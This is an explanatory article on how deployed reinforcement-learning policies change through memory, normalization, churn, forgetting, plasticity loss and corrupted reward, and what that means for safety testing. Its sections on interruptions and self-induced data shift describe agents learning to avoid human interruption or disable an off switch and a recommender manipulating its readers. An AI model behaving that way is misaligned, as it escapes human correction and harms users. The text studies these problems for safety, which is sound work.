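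AlphaZero's move also depends on how many lines its search explores. With a fixed time limit, a faster computer explores more lines and may choose a different move. If the program keeps search results from one move to the next, those results are part of its internal state.

A calculation at decision time can also make a frozen policy more cautious as an episode goes on. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave simulated agents a safety budget that they used up by running into hazards. A frozen network predicts the cost $q(a)$ that each action will lead to over the rest of the episode. With $B$ left in the budget, the program multiplies the action's probability by

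$$e^{-\max(0,\; q(a) - B)}$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. An action with a predicted cost of 3 keeps its full weight when 5 is left in the budget, but only 14% of it when 1 is left. In a grid world with a hidden goal and hidden hazards, agents with this check had an average return of 0.90 and an average cost of 0.9, compared with 0.81 and 2.0 for agents without it. No parameter changed during these tests.

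### How memory can do the work of learning

Memory allows much larger changes. A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A transformer uses a stored record of recent steps. Freezing fixes the weights, which determine how either network uses its memory, but the contents of the memory still change with every observation.

Training can make this memory work much like learning. Suppose engineers train a walking robot in simulation and use domain randomization to vary the floor's friction between episodes. The policy can't sense friction directly, but the best way to step depends on it. A network that uses the last few slips to adjust its next step earns more reward than one that ignores them, so training shifts the weights toward making that adjustment.

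Probability theory gives the best guess such a network could make. Say the floor is equally likely to be ice or carpet, and a foot slips on 60% of steps on ice and 10% on carpet. After one slip, the probability of ice is $0.6/(0.6+0.1)$, or 86%. A second slip raises it to 97%, and a firm step then lowers it to 94%. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, give the general rule:

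$$b_t(\xi) \propto p(\xi) \prod p_\xi(o', r \mid o, a)$$

where $\xi$ is the hidden property, $p(\xi)$ is its probability at the start, and the product runs over every step in memory. Each factor is the chance of the observed result if $\xi$ were true. The network doesn't have to store these probabilities explicitly, as long as its calculation has the same effect.

OpenAI's robot hand, which could sometimes solve a Rubik's cube, was an early demonstration that a frozen policy can still adapt. The team trained a recurrent policy on simulations with widely varying cube sizes, gravity and other properties, then ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped a cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the team wiped the policy's hidden state after the tenth flip, the next flip was slower, and the hand then sped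 up again. The weights and the simulated physics had stayed the same, so at least part of the improvement must have come from the hidden state.

The team also trained a small separate network to predict from the hidden state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a trial it did little better than chance, but within seconds it was right over 80% of the time. Its accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50–60% on the Rubik's cube task, perhaps because mass matters less for turning a face. Across four policies for a simpler block-turning task, accuracy for size rose from 68% to 83% as the training simulations became more varied.

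This kind of adaptation has limits. When the team disabled a random joint partway through a trial, failures rose sharply and then became rarer, but the hand never quite did as well as one with a joint disabled from the start. The hidden state may have settled on information from before the damage, or the hand may have had fewer flips to adjust.

### From half a second of memory to many falls

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used separate networks for walking and for estimating the conditions the robot is walking in. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, trains a four-legged robot in two phases. In the first, the simulator supplies 17 numbers describing the conditions, including friction, load and the strength of each motor. One network compresses them to eight, which the walking policy takes as input. A real robot can't measure most of the original 17, so in the second phase another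 network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight from the last half second of states and actions. It can do this because a joint responds differently to the same command when the robot carries a load or its foot slips.

On the real robot, the module updates its eight estimates 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second, with all weights frozen. The robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-wrapped feet in 90% of runs. In one run that Kumar and colleagues analyzed, two of the estimates shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed shifted while the floor was slippery. The robot also carried a 12-kilogram load, equal to its own weight. Without the module, it mostly stayed upright under loads above 8 kilograms but did not move forward. In simulation, the success rate was 52% without the module, 74% with it, and 76% when the policy received the true values.

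A robot needs more than half a second of experience to work out how to control an unfamiliar body. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots, with a memory that can reach back many seconds and carries over from one attempt to the next. When they locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight, and was walking on three legs after two or three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before swinging its thighs widely enough to move. A robot on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third.

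These demonstrations show what is possible more than how often it works. In broader simulated tests, the policy controlled ten robot models it had not been trained on and covered 96% of the distance to a goal on average, close to the 99% covered by policies trained for each robot. Training it took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for a single robot.

### In-context reinforcement learning

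If the memory also includes past rewards, a frozen agent can learn a new task by trial and error. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Unlike the frozen Q-learner in the corridor, such an agent could stop walking to an empty goal.

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test in which agents with frozen weights repeatedly chose among options with unknown payoffs. The best options were the opposite of those in training, yet the agents did better as their history grew, which they could not have done by repeating memorized answers.

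*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives three reasons to adapt without updating weights: a deployed system may be unable to compute the updates, they can need careful tuning, and they can erase earlier skills. El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues (2023) observed the last problem in *Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation*, where simulated controllers lost earlier skills within a few ordinary updates on new data.

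A network can have a memory without using it. Run and Ding's test pairs the same observation with two different histories. If the agent is learning from its history, its choice should change in the direction the evidence supports.

For a deployed agent, the main danger is old evidence that no longer applies. Suppose the robot on ice takes 50 steps and slips on 30 of them, then walks onto carpet. If it assumed the floor never changes, it would need nearly 70 steps on carpet to rate carpet as more likely than ice. Forgetting old evidence faster would help here, but Run and Ding point out that such evidence can become useful again when old conditions return.

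The agent can also fail when it runs for longer than it did in training. Kwon and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated car on histories of about 20 episodes and then ran it, frozen, for 100. The policy's return was 0.91 in episode 20, 0.04 in episode 50 and 0.05 in episode 100. A simpler simulated robot's return fell from 0.64 in episode 20 to 0.34 in episode 100, while its cost per episode rose from 1.7 to 11.5. The agents' memory never held more steps than it had in training, so limiting the memory's length was not enough to prevent the decline.

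An engineer who tested the car for 20 episodes would have approved it. Training on longer histories may help. In the grid world, a policy trained on about 50 episodes of history had a return of 0.98 in episode 50, while one trained on about 10 had 0.53. Clearing the memory at intervals might also help, but the agent would have to work out the task again each time.

### Averages that go on updating

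Some changes come from the software around the network. Networks train better when their inputs are of similar size, so many programs normalize each sensor reading $x$ before passing it on:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The program estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the readings so far. Because these estimates are not weights, an engineer who freezes only the weights can leave them updating.

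A user of RLlib, a widely used reinforcement learning library, reported this problem in a forum post, *Freezing observation filter for a policy server*. The user said that the library's normalizer kept updating its mean and standard deviation while a trained policy was in service. The user reproduced the behaviour in versions 1.6.0 and 1.13.0 of Ray, the software that includes RLlib, and asked how to stop it. This is one user's report about old versions, but engineers can easily check for the same behaviour in any system.

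The effect can be large. Suppose a motor normally draws 10 amps, with a standard deviation of 2. After normalization, a reading of 14 amps reaches the network as 2, which is unusually high. If a worn gearbox keeps the current near 14 for weeks, the mean drifts up to 14 and the same reading reaches the network as 0, which is normal. The frozen network would treat a strained motor as a healthy one. The same drift would help if a sensor's readings had shifted while the machine was fine. In both cases, the policy in use differs from the one engineers tested.

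### The DeepMind table tennis robot

Before Ace, Google DeepMind built a table tennis robot that adjusted to its opponents during play. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the robot won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played. It beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players, and lost to all the advanced ones.

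The robot has 17 small networks, each trained for one skill, such as a fast backhand or a forehand aimed to the left. Four return serves and 13 are for rallies. In a rally, another network first chooses forehand or backhand. Five hand-written rules then produce a shortlist of skills, and the program draws one at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{H_i + R_i}}{\sum_j e^{H_j + R_j}}$$

$R_i$ is the skill's expected success rate against similar balls, taken from tables the team compiled before the matches. $H_i$ is a preference that the robot adjusts after each shot, depending on whether the ball landed on the opponent's side. It makes these adjustments using a policy gradient with one parameter per skill. The robot also keeps statistics on how well the opponent returns balls on each side, and some of the rules use these statistics.

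Suppose two skills are on the shortlist, with expected success rates of 0.7 and 0.5 and equal preferences. The robot picks the first skill 55% of the time. If it keeps missing with that skill against this opponent and the skill's preference drops by 1, the robot picks it only 31% of the time for the same ball.

During a match, the robot updated its preferences and opponent statistics, but the rules and the weights of the skill networks and the forehand–backhand network stayed fixed. It kept its preferences from game to game against the same person, then reset them to the same standard set for each new opponent.

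The robot's preferences for forehand skills often moved by 50% or more over three games, while those for backhand skills barely changed. Against intermediate players, the robot won every first game, did worse in the second and recovered somewhat in the third. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that the players had found the robot's weaknesses by the second game and that the robot had adapted by the third. This is plausible, but the players were still adapting too, and the preferences were updated in every match, so we can't tell from these results how much the updates helped.

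The robot was therefore only partly frozen. Reward kept adjusting some of its parameters, which could change how often it used a stroke. But every stroke came from a network with fixed weights, so learning could not change how the robot carried it out. D'Ambrosio and colleagues give this stability as a reason for using separate skills, because engineers don't have to retest a skill once they know how it performs.

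Freezing only part of a policy gives much less assurance when the part that still learns can alter the movement itself. Some of the robot's skills include an adapter, a small add-on that multiplies each of the eight joint commands by one number and adds another. An adapter has only 2,800 parameters, compared with 10,000 in the skill network. The team trained the adapters before the matches. If the adapters had kept training during play, they could have changed any movement, even with the skill network frozen.

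### Changing weights without a reward

The method Policy Adaptation during Deployment does change the main network's weights (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, 2020). It is meant for robots that receive no reward after deployment. A real-world reward often requires human feedback or careful engineering, neither of which scales well (Robohub, *Self-supervised policy adaptation during deployment*, 2021).

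The method splits the policy into an encoder, which turns camera images into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into an action. A third network takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action the robot took between them. The robot knows what it did, so it always has the right answer. With $\theta_e$ for the encoder's weights, each step in service makes the update

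$$\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_e} \left\| a_t - g\big(e(s_t),\, e(s_{t+1})\big) \right\|^2$$

where $e$ is the encoder, $g$ is the guessing network, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the images, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The guessing network updates as well, while the head stays frozen. At the end of the episode, the weights return to their original values.

Hansen and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation and tested it on a real table, with 25 runs in each condition. The comparison policy had the same training but received no updates after deployment.

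| Task and setting | Frozen | Adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, plain table | 100% | 100% |
| Reach, patterned cloth | 56% | 80% |
| Reach, moving disco lights | 88% | 92% |
| Push a cube, plain table | 92% | 100% |
| Push a cube, patterned cloth | 64% | 88% |
| Push a cube, moving disco lights | 72% | 84% |

A difference of 24 points is only six runs, so luck could explain much of the result in any single row. But the adapting policy did better in all five settings where the frozen one had room to improve.

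Whether the updates help depends on the guessing task. In a simulated maze with new lighting, updates based on guessing the action lowered the average return from 239 to −460. When the network instead had to guess how far an image had been rotated, the updates raised the return from −84 to 312. Without a reward, the robot has no direct measure of whether its updates are helping or hurting.

Freezing the head does little to limit the change. The head always gives the same action for the same features, but the encoder now produces different features from the same image.

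### Checking that a system is unchanged

To call a deployed system unchanged, engineers need to account for each of the following.

| What can change | What to hold fixed or reset |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The weights of every network, including adapters, and any learned preferences |
| Memory | Its starting contents, how much it holds, and how often it is cleared |
| Input normalization | The mean and standard deviation, saved along with the weights |
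| Stored statistics | Records about opponents, users or past jobs, cleared or restored from a saved copy |
| Random numbers | The seed; otherwise, compare frequencies over many runs |
| Search | The number of lines explored, instead of the time allowed, and any stored results |
| Settings passed to the policy | Goals, safety budgets and requested skills |
| Surrounding software | Versions and settings of camera processing, predictors and joint controllers |

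Engineers can check most of this by recording the system's inputs and actions during testing, then replaying those inputs later from the same starting state and with the same seed. If the actions differ by more than rounding error, something in the table has changed. For an agent with memory, the recording should run for as long as the agent will work between resets. The simulated car would have passed a 20-episode replay and still failed by episode 50.

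## How behaviour drifts when learning continues

An agent that keeps learning after deployment will eventually fail a replay test, because it is supposed to change. Engineers then need to know how much its behaviour has changed and why. Agents drift when the world around them changes, but they also drift when it stays the same.

### Measuring drift

Behavioural drift is a change over time in what an agent does with the same inputs. To measure it, engineers can save a set of test states, along with the contents of any memory, and compare the old policy $\pi$ with the new policy $\pi'$ on each one:

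$$W(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)|$$

$W(s)$ is 0 if the two policies have the same probability of choosing each action in state $s$, and 1 if they have no action in common. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues average $W(s)$ over many states in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). For an agent that always takes its top-rated action, this average is the share of states in which that action has changed.

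The Q-learning agent in the corridor shows why the probabilities matter. Between episodes 3 and 6, after the reward had gone, "right" kept the higher value at both positions, so the share of changed top choices is zero. But at a temperature of 0.2, the probability of going right fell from 90% to 85% at A and from 99% to 63% at B. $W$ over the two positions averages 0.20.

Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

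$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi'(a \mid s)}$$

It becomes very large when the new policy almost never takes an action that the old one often took. If a robot's policy outputs joint angles, the average distance between the old and new angles is easier to interpret.

A network's parameters can change without its behaviour drifting. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But a tiny change in the weights can switch the chosen action if two actions have nearly equal values. Comparing two sets of weights therefore doesn't show how much the behaviour has changed. A drift score depends on which states are tested, and it doesn't show whether the new behaviour is better or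 worse.

### Policy churn

A deep Q-network, or DQN, uses a neural network in place of Q-learning's table of values. Schaul and colleagues trained two DQN-based agents on 15 Atari games and compared each network with a copy that was one update older. A single update changed the top-rated action in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. When they asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the top-rated action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

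If each update changes an agent's preferred action in 10% of states, ten million updates will change it about a million times in an average state. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. Much of this change, which Schaul and colleagues call policy churn, therefore does not improve the agent.

Schaul and colleagues attribute churn, the frequent switching of a network's preferred actions during training, to the network using the same weights in every state. Updating a network on 32 stored steps also shifts the values of unrelated states, whereas updating a table changes only one entry. Because each batch is a small, noisy sample, these shifts are partly random, and even a small one can reverse the ranking of two actions with similar values. Churn stayed high when the researchers fixed the training data, so changing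 data cannot be the main cause. It dropped sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear function, and when they used a method that widens the gap between the best action's value and the others. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that unintended changes in the values and in the policy reinforce each other.

Churn often doesn't change the score because many actions are equally good. In an open room, going up and then left leads to the same place as going left and then up. During training, churn can help, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries more things. In many of the games, agents learned well without deliberate random actions, but their performance often collapsed when Schaul and colleagues removed both the random actions and the churn.

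If a deployed robot keeps learning, its behaviour can change in ways nobody has tested. A robot that passed people on the left during testing might pass them on the right a few updates later, with no loss of reward, even if its environment stays the same. Freezing the policy prevents this, but chance then determines which of many equally good policies the engineers keep. The evidence comes mainly from agents that choose actions by their estimated value. Schaul and colleagues thought that agents with separate policy networks might change less, but one preliminary result hinted that their behaviour also changes a lot between updates.

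### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that it can happen even within one unchanging game, because of the order in which the agent meets situations. Every episode begins at the start of the game, so at first nearly all the training data come from there. Training on those data also changes weights that the agent needs later in the game, and there are almost no data from the later stages to correct the damage.

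Montezuma's Revenge is a video game set in a series of rooms full of traps. Wołczyk and colleagues first trained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then on the whole game. While the agent practiced the earlier rooms, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started to reach Room 7 again, but did not return to its original level.

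The same problem occurred with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a bolt and push an object around a wall, in that order. The arm began with the last two skills and lost both while it was learning the first two. It ended up doing no better than an arm that had started from nothing. After 100,000 steps of training on the full sequence, the policy still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions for the last skill, but its success rate on that skill was zero. A moderate average drift can thus destroy a skill that takes many correct actions in a row.

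One remedy is to store states from the earlier training in a set $\mathcal{B}$ and penalize the new policy for departing from the old one there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}}\big[\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\,\big]$$

Training now penalises drift, measured on a fixed set of states. With this penalty, the arm completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts, and the game agent kept its skill in Room 7.

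A variant called kickstarting applies the penalty in the states the agent is currently visiting. Wołczyk and colleagues tested it in the dungeon game NetHack on a policy that had learned by imitating a rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points. Further training by reward alone made the policy worse, but adding kickstarting raised its score to over 10,000. In Montezuma's Revenge and the arm tasks, kickstarting failed because it also held the agent to the old policy in the early stages, where that policy had never learned what to do.

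This kind of penalty would preserve a robot's habit of opening the wrong drawer just as much as its skill at opening drawers, so engineers need to know which old behaviour is worth keeping and where.

The rules of these tasks never changed, so an agent can forget a skill even in a stable world if it has not recently been in situations that use it. A delivery robot that kept learning through a dry summer could forget how to walk on ice, or forget a safety precaution it seldom needed. Freezing prevents this completely because the weights that hold the old skill do not change.

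### Loss of plasticity

An agent can also lose some of its ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed this with a simulated ant-like robot that had to walk forward as fast and efficiently as it could. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. The ant learned well until the friction first changed, then did worse and worse.

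Training also failed when the friction stayed constant. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. The network's weights had grown, its units had become less diverse, and most of them had become dormant. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input has a gradient of zero, so training can no longer adjust the weights leading into it.

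Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a few of the least-used units new random incoming weights during training. A unit counts as little used if its typical output, multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights, is small. The outgoing weights are reset to zero, so the replacement barely disturbs what the network already does. In one image-recognition test, the method replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. On the ant, they combined it with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, and performance kept improving throughout the constant-friction experiment.

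Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that PPO can lose plasticity even when new tasks resemble the old ones. Their agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in small mazes, and each round of training used 100 new mazes. Agents that kept their weights from round to round did worse than agents that started each round from random weights, although all the mazes came from the same distribution. Juliani and Ash distinguish this from collapse during training on unchanging data, which is closer to what happened to the ant on constant friction.

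Several existing remedies did poorly in tests. Resetting only the network's last layer did not solve the problem, and a method called plasticity injection did worse in the mazes than no remedy. The methods that worked best kept pulling the weights back toward their starting distribution. One of these, a soft form of "shrink and perturb", multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 after each update and adds a small amount of random noise.

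### Shrinking exploration as a cause

Part of the ant's trouble may have a simpler explanation. For continuous actions such as torques, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve. The network sets the mean $\mu$, and training also adjusts the width $\sigma$, which often shrinks as training goes on. For a single action $a$, the gradient in the policy update is

$$\nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla \mu$$

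The action typically lies about $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the policy's action distribution, away from the mean, so the gradient grows roughly as $1/\sigma$. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) derived a similar bound for PPO and showed that the curvature of its training objective can grow as $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about 10 times larger and the curvature about 100 times larger, so a step size that used to work can overshoot.

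When Grieco and colleagues reran the ant experiment with changing friction, $\sigma$ collapsed along with the reward under standard PPO. L2 regularization and continual backpropagation kept $\sigma$ larger. When the team forced $\sigma$ in standard PPO to follow the path it had taken under L2 regularization, standard PPO earned about as much reward as the regularized agent. They also tested the final policies without random noise, as engineers often deploy them, and continual backpropagation earned 20% less than either of the other two.

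They also tried the idea on a seven-joint robot arm. After training the arm in simulation to reach target positions, they locked its base joint and trained it further. Policies that started this further training with $\sigma$ reset to 1 adapted much better. On the real arm, one such policy averaged a score of 0.045 over 50 targets, compared with about −0.01 for policies without the reset. They ran only one trained policy per method on the real arm, but the simulated results covered 30 training runs per method.

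A shrinking $\sigma$ cannot explain every case, because some networks that lose plasticity have no $\sigma$. Dohare and colleagues also found loss of plasticity in image classifiers, and Juliani and Ash found it in agents that chose from a short list of moves.

Results for other agents are mixed. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN and its successor Rainbow lost plasticity, and that a different activation function reduced the loss but did not stop forgetting. In *Forager* (2026), which introduces a test environment for continual learning, DQN showed no severe loss, and pulling PPO's weights toward their initial values eliminated its loss of plasticity. All the agents in *Forager* used layer normalization, a rescaling of signals inside the network, which may explain part of the difference. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity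 in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) eliminated the loss by storing past data and processing it with a transformer, but they tested this on prediction tasks, not on an agent choosing its own actions.

How fast the world changes may also matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) calls abrupt switches between tasks artificial and shows that networks can keep their plasticity when change is gradual. This suggests that a robot whose joints wear slowly would be more likely to keep learning well than one that gets a new gripper. However, Dohare and colleagues saw errors rise in a small network whose inputs changed slowly, so gradual change does not guarantee that a network keeps its plasticity.

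Freezing a policy stops it from losing more plasticity, and a frozen policy doesn't need to learn. But freezing doesn't restore the plasticity already lost, so the policy may learn poorly if engineers later resume training from the same weights. This is another reason to start each round of batch retraining from an earlier model, as Amin and colleagues do with π∗0.6.

### Data that the agent changes itself

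An agent's actions affect what it sees next, and therefore what it learns from. If a delivery robot drives aggressively, people may start to avoid its corridor, and its later data will come from an empty corridor. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learning systems come to exploit this influence. For example, a news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by making its readers more predictable.

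Setting the discount factor to zero seems to remove the agent's incentive to give up immediate reward for future reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current step's reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1, so an agent that counts only immediate reward should always defect.

In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent's previous action affected its current reward, but the agent couldn't observe that action and usually repeated it. Its reward was 0 when it cooperated repeatedly and −0.5 when it defected repeatedly, so cooperating could look as good as defecting, even though defecting always gave 0.5 more reward on the current step.

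Selection among agents can have the same effect. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of simple learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Learners that reliably defected when trained alone often cooperated under this selection, because those that had given up some immediate reward to get more later scored higher. In a simulated news service, selection improved the predictions but also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. A company that regularly copied the weights of its best-scoring robots to the others would apply similar pressure, even if each robot learned only from immediate reward.

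Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited another learner. This greatly reduced cooperation in the simple game but did not work in the news service.

The rules of both environments stayed fixed, but the agents changed the conditions they learned from. Freezing an agent stops it from learning to exploit its influence but doesn't remove the influence. A frozen recommender would still change its readers' interests, and a policy that had learned in training to make its own work easier would keep doing so.

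### Learning from interruptions

When people stop a robot that is still learning, it can learn from the interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. An outdoor job is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. If it could disable its off switch, it might learn to do that instead.

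Their solution begins by treating an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's own actions. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a preset policy, such as stopping or backing away. Whether it learns to avoid the button then depends on the update rule. Q-learning's update uses the value of the best action in the next state. A close relative called Sarsa instead moves the value of an action toward

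$$R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1})$$

where $A_{t+1}$ is the action that the agent actually takes in the next state, even if an interruption forces it.

In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can stay in one place and earn 0.9 per step, or go back and forth between two places and earn 1 per step. In the second place, an operator interrupts it at least half the time and forces an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Going back and forth is worth 2 without interruptions and less than 1.75 with them. Sarsa includes the interruptions in its value estimates, so the agent learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning's estimate for going back and forth still converges to 2, so the agent keeps going to the second place.

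Sarsa can be fixed with a small change to its update, which after an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this version and Q-learning both end up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. The proofs require a finite set of states, suitable learning rates, and interruptions that still leave the agent enough chances to try every action. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-gradient methods, which are used to train many robots, are as easy to fix.

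The engineers also have to record the takeover correctly. If they log only that the warehouse robot went outside and then ended up indoors without a reward, even Q-learning will learn a low value for going outside. Deleting the interrupted episodes isn't safe either, because it would leave the robot with data only from dry days.

Interruptions can cause this drift even when nothing else in the world changes. A robot with frozen weights can't update them to avoid the people who stop it, but it might still learn to avoid them if it adapts through its memory. Freezing also doesn't remove any avoidance it learned in training.

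### Corrupted reward

All of these mechanisms can operate even when the reward is accurate. A deployed agent may also have to learn from a failing sensor or from a person who deliberately gives it false ratings.

Suppose a robot can grip parts carefully, which works 80% of the time, or carelessly, which works 50% of the time. A success earns 1, and the robot's value estimates are 0.8 and 0.5. A hostile user now rates every careless grip a success. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the careless grip after $n$ false ratings is

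$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.9^n$$

The careless grip's estimated value passes 0.8 at the ninth false rating, and the robot then prefers that grip. With a learning rate of 0.01, the user would need to give 92 false ratings to cause the same switch, but the robot would also adapt about ten times more slowly to a real change.

False failures can do more lasting harm. If a broken sensor reports every careful grip as a failure, five reports are enough to lower the robot's estimate for the careful grip from 0.8 to 0.47, below the careless grip's 0.5. By the time someone repairs the sensor, the robot has stopped using the careful grip, and it will never find out that this grip works unless it explores. After the hostile user leaves, by contrast, the robot goes on gripping carelessly, sees the real failures and corrects its estimate.

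The parts and the gripper can stay the same while this happens, because only the report of success is wrong. A frozen policy that receives no reward is not affected. D'Ambrosio and colleagues' table tennis robot was only partly frozen, so a faulty ball detector could have made it avoid its best stroke but could not have changed how it played that stroke. A policy retrained in batches can also learn from corrupted records, but engineers have a chance to catch the error when they test the new version.

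## The case for freezing in testing and in law

Testing a new version protects people only if the version that goes to work is the one that engineers tested. This is the main argument for freezing, and it has four steps:

1. A test describes the policy that engineers tested, under the conditions of the test.
2. Continued learning can change that policy in ways that nobody has tested.
3. Some of those changes are harmful, and people may not notice them in time.
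4. Developers should therefore freeze any system whose failures are costly, or retest it after each change.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a general argument of this kind, using the example of an imaginary language-model coding assistant called CodeBot. Evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, and it then keeps learning from its users. Many users who object to a refusal turn out to have a legitimate reason, so CodeBot gradually refuses less, although nobody attacked it or intended the change.

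A robot could drift in a similar way. If people nearly always step aside for a delivery robot, it might learn to brake later and later. The test report would then describe a policy the robot no longer used.

### What 3,000 trials can show

Suppose engineers run a robot through 3,000 trials and it never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

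$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1%. A robot that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test.

If the robot learns during the test and its policy changes every 100 trials, the 3,000 trials cover 30 different policies. The current policy has been tested at most 100 times, so the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3%, thirty times higher than if the policy had been frozen, even though the robot has never failed.

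The other 2,900 trials show that the average failure rate of the 30 policies was probably below 0.1%. But the average would also be 0.1% if the first 29 policies never failed and the latest failed 3% of the time, and people will have to work next to the latest one.

The calculation assumes that every trial of a policy has the same chance of failure, that the trials don't affect each other, that test conditions match the job, and that someone notices every failure. Real tests often don't meet these conditions. Testers learn less from 3,000 attempts with the same ten objects than from 3,000 attempts with varied objects. For a policy with memory, each trial also has to last as long as the robot will work between resets.

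The 3% figure also assumes that trials of the earlier policies provide no information about the current one. This is too strict, because a small update usually leaves most behaviour unchanged. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore suggests drift bounds, which require a deployed model to stay within a measured distance of the version that evaluators tested.

Such a bound has to be very tight before the old test result carries over. Suppose the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's by at most $w$ in every state, using the measure $W(s)$ from the previous section. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the failure rate can then rise by at most

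$$1 - (1-w)^T \approx wT$$

With 50 steps and $w = 0.001$, the rise could be almost 5 percentage points, far more than a limit of 0.1%. To guarantee a rise of no more than 0.1 percentage points, $w$ would have to be about 0.00002.

This is the worst case, in which every changed action causes a failure. Most updates would do far less damage, but the guarantee holds only if the bound holds in every state, and engineers can check only a sample. In Schaul and colleagues' Atari agents, a single update changed the preferred action in at least 5% of states. Thousands of successful trials with earlier versions are a good reason to expect the robot still works, but they don't show that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts.

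### Testing the learner as a whole

Engineers could reply by proposing to test the agent's starting weights and learning rule instead, since these stay the same even if its current weights change every second. They would run many copies of the agent through simulated working lives and count how many ever became dangerous.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* similarly states that nobody can qualify each version of a system that learns in operation, so the safety case has to cover the learning itself.

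This reply is right in principle. Testing doesn't require fixed weights, and engineers already have to test a frozen policy with memory as something that changes with experience. But one trial now lasts a whole working life. To show that fewer than one copy in a thousand goes wrong within a year, engineers would need about 3,000 simulated robot-years without a failure.

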